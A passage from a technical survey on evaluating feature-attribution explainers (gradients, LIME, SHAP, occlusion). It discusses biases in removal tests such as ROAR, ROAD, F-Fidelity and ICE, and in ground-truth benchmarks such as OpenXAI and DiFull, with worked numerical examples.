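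Duplicated features cause a similar problem. Suppose two features always have the same value and the model uses only the first. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to the first, but if that feature is removed and the model is retrained, the new model uses the second and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every copy is removed, and they test several levels of removal for that reason.

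### Information in the shape of the gaps

A retrained network can also learn from which pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explainer highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network can then classify the image by which side is blank, so its accuracy stays high and the good explainer gets a bad score.

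They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I(A; B)$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an altered image $x'$, a class $C$ and a mask $M$ that marks the removed pixels,

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only $I(x'; C \mid M)$, the information in the remaining pixel values, and not $I(M; C)$, the information the mask reveals on its own. The last term would offset $I(M; C)$, but it is zero whenever the mask is visible in the altered image, as it is when all removed pixels have the same colour.

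Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a network on masks alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients gave almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for complete images.

The ROAD test fills in the removed pixels in a way that hides the mask. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where missing pixels touch, their values depend on each other, so the test solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the pattern.

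ROAD's method of filling in removed pixels made the results much more consistent. With a fixed fill colour, ranking eight explainers by removing the most important pixels first had a correlation of −0.01 with ranking them by removing the least important first. With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also made less difference. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, up from 0.15. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to score one explainer from 3,903 seconds to 33.

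The eight explainers were Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals on the way back) and three averaged versions of each. Neither LIME nor SHAP was tested. LIME's masks might leak even more class information under ROAR, because its superpixels tend to follow the outlines of objects.

### Both tests reward blurred maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAD doesn't remove. They ran ROAR on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, with two rankings that contain no information about the model. With the first, ROAR removes scattered random pixels, and with the second, it removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining, where lower accuracy counts as a better ranking.

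| Share of image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

A network can reconstruct a scattered pixel from its neighbours but not the middle of a large gap. Song and colleagues therefore suspected that blurring a heatmap, which makes its highest-ranked pixels cluster together, would improve its score. They blurred nine kinds of map, including random scores and an edge detector, and compared average accuracies on three datasets at three levels of removal. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Yet a blur that uses only the heatmap can't add information about the model, because processing a signal never increases the information it carries about its source (the data processing inequality).

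They also prove that ROAR can score an uninformative attribution above an informative one. Suppose the label is the first of two coin flips. One attribution reflects the model, and ranks the first flip highest in half the cases and the second flip highest in the other half. After ROAR removes the top-ranked flip, the best possible retrained model is right 75 per cent of the time. A constant attribution that always ranks the first flip highest lowers this to 50 per cent, so ROAR scores it higher, although it contains no information about the model.

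These experiments tested only gradient-based explainers, so we can only infer that LIME and occlusion, which score whole regions, would benefit. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an earlier ROAR experiment that is consistent with this inference. For Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a SHAP variant that uses a backward pass), accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and an optimised-mask method, which both produce smooth maps, did much better. They also slightly beat the paper's own explainer until the researchers smoothed its maps too.

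Ordinary deletion favours scattered pixels and ROAR favours compact regions, so switching tests could reverse the ranking of gradient-based and gradient-free explainers even if the explanations stayed the same. A tester can reduce this effect by having every explainer rank the same regions. For example, averaging the gradient within each of LIME's superpixels would let the test remove regions of the same shape for both explainers.

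### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

ROAR leaks class information because it trains each new network on inputs masked by the explainer under test. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning the model on inputs with features removed at random, independently of any explainer. The model learns to handle missing features but cannot learn which mask shapes go with which class. During the test, another random masking step keeps the altered inputs similar to those used in fine-tuning.

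To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues compared explainers with deliberately degraded versions of themselves, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier measures did, which shows that it can detect damage to an explainer. The check can't show whether F-Fidelity is fair between SHAP and gradients, because a degraded copy of SHAP still estimates removal effects and a degraded gradient still estimates slopes. Zheng and colleagues also don't mention LIME or SHAP in their summary of the check.

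If the fine-tuning masks consist of scattered pixels, an image with a missing superpixel may still differ from the model's training inputs, which would restore some of the advantage of explainers that grey out whole regions. Fine-tuning on gaps of several shapes should reduce that advantage.

Fine-tuning can also change how well the families perform. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to text and found that gradient-based explanations scored better on the fine-tuned models than under a version of ROAR. The paper suggests two causes: the test has no leak, and gradients tend to behave better on robust models, which fine-tuning with masks may produce. The second cause would affect the model's gradients rather than the fairness of the test. A tester can separate the two by computing all explanations on the original model and using the fine-tuned one only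 for scoring.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that a fine-tuned model is no longer the one people use. In their view, F-Fidelity tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle altered inputs, while an auditor needs to know about the model as deployed. The objection doesn't apply if the deployed model was trained on masked inputs throughout. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained such a model, Steerling-8B, by hiding a varying share of the words in each text and having the model restore them. Steerling-8B therefore has a learned representation of a missing word, so removing a word doesn't produce an unfamiliar input. Models trained in the usual way lack this representation.

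### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests for language models choose which words to remove randomly, with probabilities based on attribution scores, instead of using a fixed cutoff. Soft-NS (for sufficiency) scales each word's score to lie between 0 and 1, keeps the word with that probability, and sets the internal representations of the removed words to zero. It measures how well the kept words preserve the model's next-word predictions, from 0 (no better than an empty input) to 1 (fully preserved). Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness) instead removes words with these probabilities and measures how much the predictions change.

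In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) noticed that an explainer with larger scores keeps more words, so it does better on Soft-NS whether or not it chooses the right ones. The table gives their results for a Llama model on film reviews. Value Zeroing blanks out one word at a time inside the network, and Grad-ELLM is their own gradient-based explainer.

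| Explainer | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores come second only because they keep ten times as many words as Value Zeroing.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explainer and text, so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target $\pi$:

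$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, suppose one explainer scores three words (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) and another scores them (0.81, 0.36, 0.09). The rankings are identical, but the test keeps 1.8 words on average with the first explainer's scores and 1.26 with the second's. With $\pi = 0.6$, the first explainer needs $\alpha = 1$ and the second needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes their scores the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

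The correction changed the order of the explainers. On π-Soft-NS, Value Zeroing beat the plain gradient and random scores on the film reviews, for both Llama and Mistral. Averaged over five datasets, the plain gradient and Value Zeroing were within 0.005 of each other on both models and clearly ahead of random scores. The original gap between the two methods therefore seems to have come largely from the size of their scores.

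π-Soft-NC gives a less settled picture. On one of the two models Value Zeroing's average fell below that of random scores, and on the other the plain gradient's did. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both.

Huang and Chan tested neither LIME nor SHAP. The closest method they tested was ReAGent, which only queries the model and uses a second language model to propose replacement words. They ran it with few samples to save time, so its low scores are weak evidence about gradient-free explainers. Adding SHAP would also require deciding how to handle negative scores, which can't serve as probabilities. The correction doesn't solve the problem of unusual inputs, as Huang and Chan point out, because a sentence with some of its word representations set to zero is still unlike ordinary text.

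### Comparing with random selections

ICE, the test of Basu and Chakraborty, asks whether an explanation does better than chance. It keeps the 20 per cent of words that an explainer ranks highest, alters the rest and computes the share of the original prediction that survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

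Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. ICE then repeats this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of these random selections that the explanation beats, so 50 per cent is chance level.

ICE alters the words it doesn't keep in two ways. Deletion removes them, while infill replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that would give away the label. In the example "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", the kept words are "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model's score for a positive review is 0.78 for the full text, 0.50 for an empty input and 0.72 after deletion, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. After infill, the score is 0.61 and retention is only 0.39. The win rate also falls, from 92 per cent with deletion to 68 per cent with infill.

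Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets, using both the gradient and attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each word as it processes the text. The win rate under deletion was below 50 per cent in 18 of the 56 combinations. Fourteen of those 18 used the gradient, which often ranked a word such as "a" above the adjectives that decide whether a review is positive.

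Whether gradient or attention explainers did better depended on how the text was altered, as these win rates show. The e-SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 consists of short film reviews.

| Model and data | Alteration | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Deletion | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Infill | 42.6% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1, e-SNLI | Deletion | 85.2% | 97.2% |
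| Llama 3.1, e-SNLI | Infill | 74.0% | 90.1% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | Deletion | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | "Unknown word" token | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | Padding token | 13.4% | 21.6% |

For Llama 3.2, attention is slightly ahead under deletion but 41 points behind under infill. For GPT-2, attention leads under deletion but falls behind the gradient when a special token replaces the words, and both then do far worse than random. But switching from deletion to infill moved the win rate across 55 per cent, the paper's threshold for positive evidence, in only five of the 28 attention results.

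Attention weights need access to the model's internals, so this isn't a comparison with gradient-free explainers. LIME appears only in a smaller test on BERT, and SHAP doesn't appear. The table gives sufficiency, scored here so that higher is better.

| Dataset | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short reviews) | 0.617 | 0.492 | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.450 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.352 |
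| IMDB (long reviews) | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.519 | 0.385 |
| BoolQ (passages with a question) | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| MultiRC (passages with questions) | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.079 | 0.103 |

LIME ranks first on the two datasets with short texts and last or second to last on the three with long texts. Sampling noise could explain this if LIME used no more queries for long texts than for short ones.

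In the BERT tests, only 11.4 per cent of LIME's explanations on SST-2 were significantly better than chance, and the figure for most other combinations of explainer and dataset is 0. These tests used 100 random selections, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If the correction for multiple testing covers all 500 texts in a dataset, an explanation that beats every random selection counts as significant only if at least 49 others also do. In that case, a dataset with a reported 0 per cent could still have up to 49 explanations that beat every random selection.

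A random baseline shows whether an explanation is better than chance, but it doesn't make the test fairer between explainers. When a single text is altered in one way, the explanation with the higher retention also beats more of the random selections, so the ranking stays the same. The baseline also matches the explanation only in size. In images, randomly scattered pixels would be a poor baseline for an explainer that selects one region, as the bird photographs showed. A better baseline might apply the explainer's mask for one image to a different image, which keeps the mask's shape but breaks its link to the content.

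### How reliable are the measures themselves?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked whether removal measures give consistent results, as psychologists do with personality tests. They applied three measures to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Two remove pixels cumulatively, one starting with the most important and the other with the least. The third removes pixels individually and correlates the change in output with the attribution. The explainers were the plain gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a backward-pass method) and DeepSHAP, with an edge detector as a control. They did not test LIME or KernelSHAP.

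Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if a measure ranks the explainers identically on every image and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. When random colours replaced the pixels, no value exceeded 0.28.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a measure is wrong, because different explainers may really be better on different images. The average rankings are stronger evidence of a problem, because they changed with the fill colour and the order of removal. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked first with the average colour as the fill, and DeepSHAP ranked first with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input coming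 last, even though the edge detector doesn't use the model. With 10,000 images, the averages were precise, so testing more images would not have changed these results.

*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changes to model training that raise Krippendorff's alpha. This makes rankings more repeatable, but a test that favoured one family of explainers on every image would also have a high alpha.

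Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, report that common removal measures are poor at distinguishing advanced explainers from random scores. They blame cumulative removal, which tests the lowest-ranked pixels only after all the others have been removed. Their alternative, SaCo, divides the pixels into groups by rank and removes one group at a time. It then checks whether the higher-attribution group in each pair has the larger effect, giving more weight to pairs whose attributions differ more. They tested ten explainers but not LIME or SHAP. Occlusion also removes one part of the image while leaving the rest in place, so SaCo could bring back some of occlusion's built-in advantage.

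Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, included gradient-free explainers. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. No position carried information about the label, so they expected each explainer's top-ranked item to fall equally often in every position. They measured departures from this on a scale from 0 to 1. On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT. LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07, and Partition SHAP, a SHAP variant that removes words in nested groups, scored 0.26 for both models. The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of six combinations of model and dataset.

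Two common removal measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, did not show this. Both were close to zero for every explainer on the sequences where Kamp and colleagues checked them, and the plain gradient's values didn't stand out. But the models performed at chance level, so their predictions hardly changed whatever the test removed.

The preference may also not be a defect. A network trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, and it may really be most sensitive to the start of the sequence. Kamp and colleagues argue that the explainers must contribute to the preference, since they disagree about the same model. However, explainers that measure different quantities would disagree even if none of them were biased.

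Both models learned the task almost perfectly when trained on real sentences about cause and effect, and the pattern changed. For ModernBERT's positive examples, Partition SHAP had the strongest position preference (0.11) and LIME one of the weakest (0.01). Both explainers are gradient-free, so the strength of the preference doesn't separate gradient-based from gradient-free methods.

### Which repairs reduce the bias between families?

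In the earlier example of $5x_1 + x_2$, a removal test favours SHAP over the plain gradient. The model's formula holds for every input, so correcting for off-distribution inputs cannot remove SHAP's advantage.

A repair can remove the advantage that LIME, SHAP and occlusion get because they, like the test, depend on how the model reacts to strange inputs. Fine-tuning on random masks is the most promising way, provided that the explanations still come from the original model. Retraining should work too, but it leaks class information, favours compact regions and tests what the data contain instead of what the model uses. The π-Soft correction removes a different bias, which comes from the size of the scores and had put Value Zeroing far behind the gradient. Matching the test's reference values to the explainer's removes another bias.

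Noisy filling, random baselines and reliability statistics mainly help to reduce or detect inconsistency. ROAD's rankings agreed with one another much better, yet blurring still improved the score in nearly every comparison. Altering the input in several ways, as ICE does, reveals when a ranking depends on the type of alteration but doesn't show which ranking to believe.

There is little evidence that any of these repairs makes LIME or SHAP comparable with gradients, because most of the experiments included neither LIME nor SHAP. To check this directly, a tester could explain one network with SHAP, occlusion, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, using the same superpixels for all four, and then run the same removal test on the original network and on a copy fine-tuned with masks. If SHAP's lead shrank on the copy, the original network's reaction to unfamiliar inputs had probably inflated it.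 Any remaining lead would have to come from the fact that SHAP estimates removal effects, or from how accurately it estimates them.

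## Do tests with a known correct answer settle the comparison?

Testers can also design an experiment so that they know the right answer before any explainer runs. They can generate data from a formula that uses only certain features, assemble images from parts whose class they know, or alter the network so that some of the input cannot reach the output. Only the last method directly controls the model's behavior. With the first two, testers control the data but have to assume that the trained model relies on the intended features.

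### When the model uses a substitute

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues give an example in which that assumption fails. The label depends only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model trained on these data may base its predictions on C and D and still be accurate. An explainer that correctly identifies C and D then gets a bad score, because the benchmark scores explanations against A and B.

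In OpenXAI, they address this with a generator that creates synthetic data without such substitutes. By default, it produces ten well-separated clusters of points with 20 features. The features are independent within a cluster, and each cluster has its own feature that averages 6 there and about 0 elsewhere. For every cluster, the generator selects each feature with a probability of 25 per cent and gives the selected ones random weights between −1 and 1. Only the selected features affect the labels in that cluster, so they are the correct answer for all its points.

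Agarwal, Ley and colleagues state a theorem that the most accurate model trained on such data must use the selected features, in the right order of importance. In their proof, they assert but do not derive that if a model used other features, someone could build a more accurate one that matched the labelling rule. Even if the theorem holds, it applies only to the best possible model, not to every accurate one.

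The clusters also bias the test's correct answer towards local sensitivity, although nobody used a gradient to construct it. Suppose feature 3 identifies cluster 3. An accurate model needs feature 3 to determine which labelling rule applies, but the generator leaves it off the list for cluster 3 three times out of four. A slight change to feature 3 keeps the point in the cluster, so the gradient may be close to zero, which agrees with a list that omits the feature. Setting feature 3 to zero moves the point out of the cluster and may change the output a great deal. Occlusion and SHAP can then correctly give feature 3 a high score, but these scores count as errors when the list omits it.

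In its published results, OpenXAI takes the coefficients of a logistic regression as the truth, rather than these lists, for both the synthetic data and the real datasets. The logistic regression has one set of coefficients for all ten clusters, so it cannot represent ten different rules. Its accuracy is 81.76 per cent, against 90.32 per cent for the neural network, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The published scores therefore don't show which explainer would find the selected features.

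### A simulation with known effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated tabular data by adding up separate effects:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\, g(X_j) + \epsilon$$

The features are independent, and $g$ is linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. The features can also be binary or categorical. The true effect of feature $j$ in a given row is $\beta_j\, g(x_j)$.

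In one experiment, Koenen and Wright used 12 features, four each with weak, medium and strong effects ($\beta$ of 0.1, 0.4 and 1), and repeated the test with 200 trained networks. For each feature, they correlated the attributions with the true effects across 1,000 test rows. In an additive model, changing a fixed reference value shifts all of a feature's contributions by the same amount. Correlation ignores such a shift, so the choice of reference value doesn't lower an explainer's score.

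In another experiment, only ten of 20 features affected the outcome. Koenen and Wright took the ten features with the largest absolute attributions in each row, measured how many were among the ten that mattered, and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. A random choice would get half right on average.

| Explainer | Needs gradients? | Tracks a feature's effect from row to row | Separates used from unused features |
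|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | No: correlations scatter around zero and are negative for binary features | Almost perfectly for linear effects and categories |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Well for linear effects, moderately for others | Poorly for non-linear effects |
| Integrated Gradients, average as reference value | Yes | Well | With clear weaknesses |
| Expected Gradients | Yes | Well | Reliably |
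| SHAP | No | Well | Less well than the gradient-based approximations of Shapley values |

The plain gradient was bound to fail the first experiment on linear effects, because a linear effect has the same slope in every row while its contribution varies from row to row. The reverse happened when testers took coefficients as the truth and SHAP looked almost random.

In the second experiment the constant slope is an advantage. When a feature's value is near its average, its contribution relative to the average is close to zero, and it can rank below an irrelevant feature to which the network gives a small, accidental weight. The slope doesn't shrink in those rows, so the plain gradient moves from last place to near the top when the question changes from how much a feature contributed to whether the model uses it.

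The first experiment also doesn't separate gradient-based from gradient-free explainers, because Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients agree with SHAP. On a smooth additive model with the same reference value, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SHAP must all give feature $j$ the score $\beta_j[g(x_j) - g(x'_j)]$. They can differ only when features interact, as in $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and the simulation contains no interactions. Koenen and Wright acknowledge this limit. They conclude that disagreement between explainers comes mainly from different reference values, which is well supported for additive models but may not hold for others.

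SHAP's weaker result in the second experiment may be a matter of sampling, since Koenen and Wright gave it only 50 samples per explanation.

Independent features can't stand in for one another, but the networks still have to learn the formula. They did so on linear data, where they explained 81 per cent of the variance in the outcome, compared with 82 per cent for a linear regression, which has exactly the right form. With discontinuous effects they explained 60 per cent. Some of the remaining variance is random noise, but some may be structure that the networks missed, in which case an explainer that described the networks faithfully would score lower for leaving that structure out.

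*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each dataset with a model whose formula is given, so the correct attribution follows from the model itself. This answers the objection about substitutes, but the tester still has to decide what the correct attribution measures. XAI-Units calculates it relative to a reference value, on the grounds that reference values capture a feature's full effect and not just small local variations. A plain gradient can therefore describe one of these models perfectly and still score low.

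A benchmark that includes both SHAP and LIME may still barely cover gradient-free explainers. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME on tabular data, but its version of SHAP is DeepExplainer, which uses a backward pass, so LIME is the only gradient-free explainer of the four.

### Images assembled from parts

For images, researchers can control where the evidence is. *FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the researchers know which pixels belong to which part. They can also generate the same bird without a part, such as its beak, instead of covering that part with a grey square. The effect of removing each part could then serve as the correct answer, but this would favour explainers that estimate removal effects.

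Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested gradient-based and gradient-free explainers on mosaics of four photographs, two from a target class and two from other classes. They assume the evidence for the target class lies in its own two photographs. Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls there, so an explainer that assigns attribution at random scores about 0.5. They made 10,000 mosaics from the 1,000 ImageNet classes and applied the explainers to two ordinary networks, ResNet50 and VGG11.

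LIME had the highest mean precision on ResNet50 but the fifth highest on VGG11, where Grad-CAM came first. SHAP was close behind the leader on both networks. Integrated Gradients scored close to guessing on most of the paper's measures, including those that count negative scores. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients both need gradients, so the results again don't separate gradient-based explainers from gradient-free ones.

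Some of these differences come from the format of the explanations. Fresz and colleagues note that an explainer could get perfect precision by crediting a single pixel. In their study, LIME marks a few superpixels and leaves the rest of the mosaic blank, while Integrated Gradients gives small positive scores to pixels everywhere, and those outside the target photographs lower its precision. SHAP used square superpixels 56 pixels wide, which fit exactly into the 224-pixel photographs, so none crossed a border. Adding up every explainer's scores within the same squares before computing precision would make the comparison fairer, because positive and negative noise would partly cancel.

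The assumption about where the evidence lies can also be wrong. Fresz and colleagues built one set of mosaics from images of tabby cats and sports cars, and another from images of two similar dog breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. Precision was much lower for the dogs. The ranking of the explainers also varied more from mosaic to mosaic, with Krippendorff's alpha falling from 0.88 to 0.25 on ResNet50. A network may well treat the coat of one breed as evidence for the other, and an explainer that correctly shows this gets a low score.

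### Cutting the connections

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, make the assumption true by altering the network. Their test, DiFull, works as follows:

1. Choose ImageNet photographs that the network classifies with at least 99 per cent confidence, and arrange four of them in a two-by-two grid.
2. Pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately.
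3. Give each photograph its own classification head (the final layers that turn image features into class scores), with no connection to the other three.
4. Explain the output of one head, and compute the share of positive attribution that falls on its photograph:

$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution on the connected photograph}}{\text{positive attribution on the whole grid}}$$

A perfect explainer scores 1, and one that spreads its credit evenly across the four photographs scores 0.25. The other three photographs cannot affect the output, so any credit they receive is an error, whatever the network learned in training. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in two opposite corners. An explainer that highlights everything that looks like the class will mark both corners, although only one is connected to the output.

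The DiFull test used 2,000 explanations for each explainer, mainly on VGG19 and ResNet152. The plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients scored almost perfectly, since the gradient is exactly zero on a disconnected photograph. Occlusion did almost as well. Its patch was 16 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, so it sometimes straddled the border between two photographs, and some credit then went to pixels in the disconnected one. The test did not include LIME or SHAP.

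Grad-CAM, which is gradient-based, and RISE, which is gradient-free, both failed. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class. It averages the gradient over a whole feature map before weighting the map, so it cannot distinguish the copy the output depends on from the other one.

RISE usually gives disconnected pixels nonzero scores because it scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that keep it. For a disconnected pixel, this equals the average output over all masks, which is usually not zero. Suppose this average is 0.20, and pixels in the connected photograph score 0.25. RISE then ranks every connected pixel above every pixel in the three disconnected photographs, but its localisation score is only 0.25/(0.25 + 3 × 0.20), or 0.29. Subtracting the average output from every score would correct this without changing the ranking. Using more masks would not correct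 it, which fits the finding by Rao and colleagues that 6,000 masks gave results similar to 1,000 in a subset of their experiments.

The same gradient-based explainers look much worse when the network keeps its connections. On ordinary grids of four different classes, their positive scores at the input were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. The scores outside might be noise, or the network might really use something in the neighbouring photographs, and the ordinary grid test can't show which. Blurring the maps from Integrated Gradients improved its results on these grids considerably but slightly lowered its DiFull score, because the blur spread some of the scores into neighbouring photographs.

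### Ignored features are common ground

DiFull is fair to both families because it tests only whether an explainer gives credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. Suppose the output never depends on feature $j$, whatever values the other features take. Then the derivative with respect to $x_j$ is zero everywhere, so SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both give $j$ zero. Occlusion also gives zero, because replacing $x_j$ changes nothing. If SHAP replaces missing features independently of the others, adding $j$ to any set of features changes nothing either, so every bracketed difference in the Shapley formula is zero.

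Adding an ignored feature to the earlier example gives $f(x) = 5x_1 + x_2 + 0 \cdot x_3$. For the input (0.2, 4, 7) with reference values of zero, the plain gradient, occlusion and SHAP all correctly score $x_3$ as zero, but the gradient still ranks $x_1$ first, while occlusion and SHAP still rank $x_2$ first. A benchmark that treats one order as correct therefore favors either local sensitivity or removal effects, even if that order comes from a known formula.

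A feature should count as ignored only if it has no effect on the model's output for any input. In OpenXAI's clusters, a feature can have no effect within a cluster but a large effect outside it, so the gradient and occlusion can give different results that are both correct.

### Exceptions

The most important exception is SHAP with conditional sampling, which fills in missing features with values that are likely given the features still present. Take a model $f(x) = x_1$ that ignores $x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, follow a joint Gaussian distribution and have a correlation of 0.8. At the input (1, 1), knowing only $x_2$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8. The Shapley values are therefore

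$$a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + (1 - 0.8)\big] = 0.6, \qquad a_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.8 + 0\big] = 0.4$$

The ignored feature gets 40 per cent of the credit because it carries information about the one the model uses. Someone who wants to know which features carry information about the output may want this, but in a test of ignored features it is an error. In the example with A, B, C and D, if the model uses only C and D, conditional SHAP still gives some credit to A and B. A benchmark whose answer key wrongly lists A and B can therefore score it above an explainer that describes the model correctly.

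LIME can also give credit to an ignored feature. Sarpong and Commey say that Integrated Gradients always gives ignored features a score of zero, while LIME does so only under certain conditions. One reason is sampling error, which is small for each superpixel but adds up across a large image. Suppose a grid has 200 superpixels, 150 of them disconnected, and LIME fits 1,000 equally weighted samples in which each superpixel is on half the time. If the linear fit misses the output by about 0.1 on a typical sample, the coefficient of a disconnected superpixel varies around zero by about 0.006. Half of these coefficients are positive by chance, and they sum to about 0.38. If the connected photograph has a total positive score of 0.8, LIME's localisation score is about 0.68.

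LIME's weights can cause an error even without sampling. Suppose a model has three on/off features and outputs 1 if the first two are both on and 0 otherwise. If the seven combinations that keep at least one feature are weighted equally, an exact least-squares fit gives the first two features 0.625 each and the third 0.125, even though the model ignores the third. SHAP's weights avoid this error when SHAP uses every combination.

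A tester can separate these causes by repeating each explanation with different random draws. If the average score of the ignored features approaches zero, the explainer needs more samples. If it settles at another value, the method itself assigns them credit. Reporting the average signed score as well as $L$ would help, because $L$ leaves out the negative errors that would balance the positive ones.

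Some explainers fail even without randomness. Rao and colleagues gave a network two extra units that collected signals from the disconnected photographs and cancelled each other out. The output was unchanged, but layer-wise relevance propagation, under a rule that follows only positive contributions, moved almost all its credit to those photographs. The gradient doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on the function the network computes.

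### What a test of ignored features leaves unmeasured

Rao and colleagues call a high DiFull score necessary but not sufficient. An explainer could assign random positive scores within the connected photograph, or put all its credit on one corner, and still score 1. DiFull doesn't check the order, size or sign of the scores there, which are what most users read from a heatmap. It can also miss when an explainer gives no credit to something the model uses, as the plain gradient does wherever the output is locally flat.

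For features the model uses, a tester can sometimes choose inputs on which slopes and contributions agree. If the example's input is (1, 1, 7) instead of (0.2, 4, 7), the plain gradient, occlusion and SHAP all give (5, 1, 0), because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each one unit from their reference values. A ranking test on a linear model is then fair to all three, and a wrong order points to sampling error or a software mistake. The agreement disappears once the model is nonlinear. For $x_1^2 + 1.5\,x_2$ at (1, 1), the gradient is (2, 1.5) and the contributions are (1, 1.5), so they again rank different features first.

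## Can explanations be tested without gradients or altered inputs?

Testers can also judge an attribution by how well it helps a program or a person predict the model's outputs. This requires no gradients or altered inputs, but the method used to turn attribution scores into predictions can favour one kind of explainer.

### Predicting a decision from similar cases

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a test of this kind for tabular data, called AXE. They begin with three principles:

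- A test shouldn't always prefer the same explanation for every row of data.
- It shouldn't always prefer the same explanation for every model.
- Its result shouldn't change when the model changes only on inputs unlike the real data.

They argue that existing tests break these principles. A test that treats a linear model's coefficients as the true explanation has the same correct answer for every row. If it compares only signs and ranks, it can't distinguish a model with coefficients (0.99, 0.01) from one with (0.99, 0.98), although the first hardly uses its second feature. OpenXAI's prediction gap breaks the third principle because it adds noise to the input. Like Han and colleagues, they add that an explainer fitted to the same alterations the test uses wins by definition.

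The third objection is the strongest. A user who wants slopes should get the same list for every row of a linear model, and comparing the sizes of the scores would answer the second objection. AXE ignores those sizes too. It has four steps:

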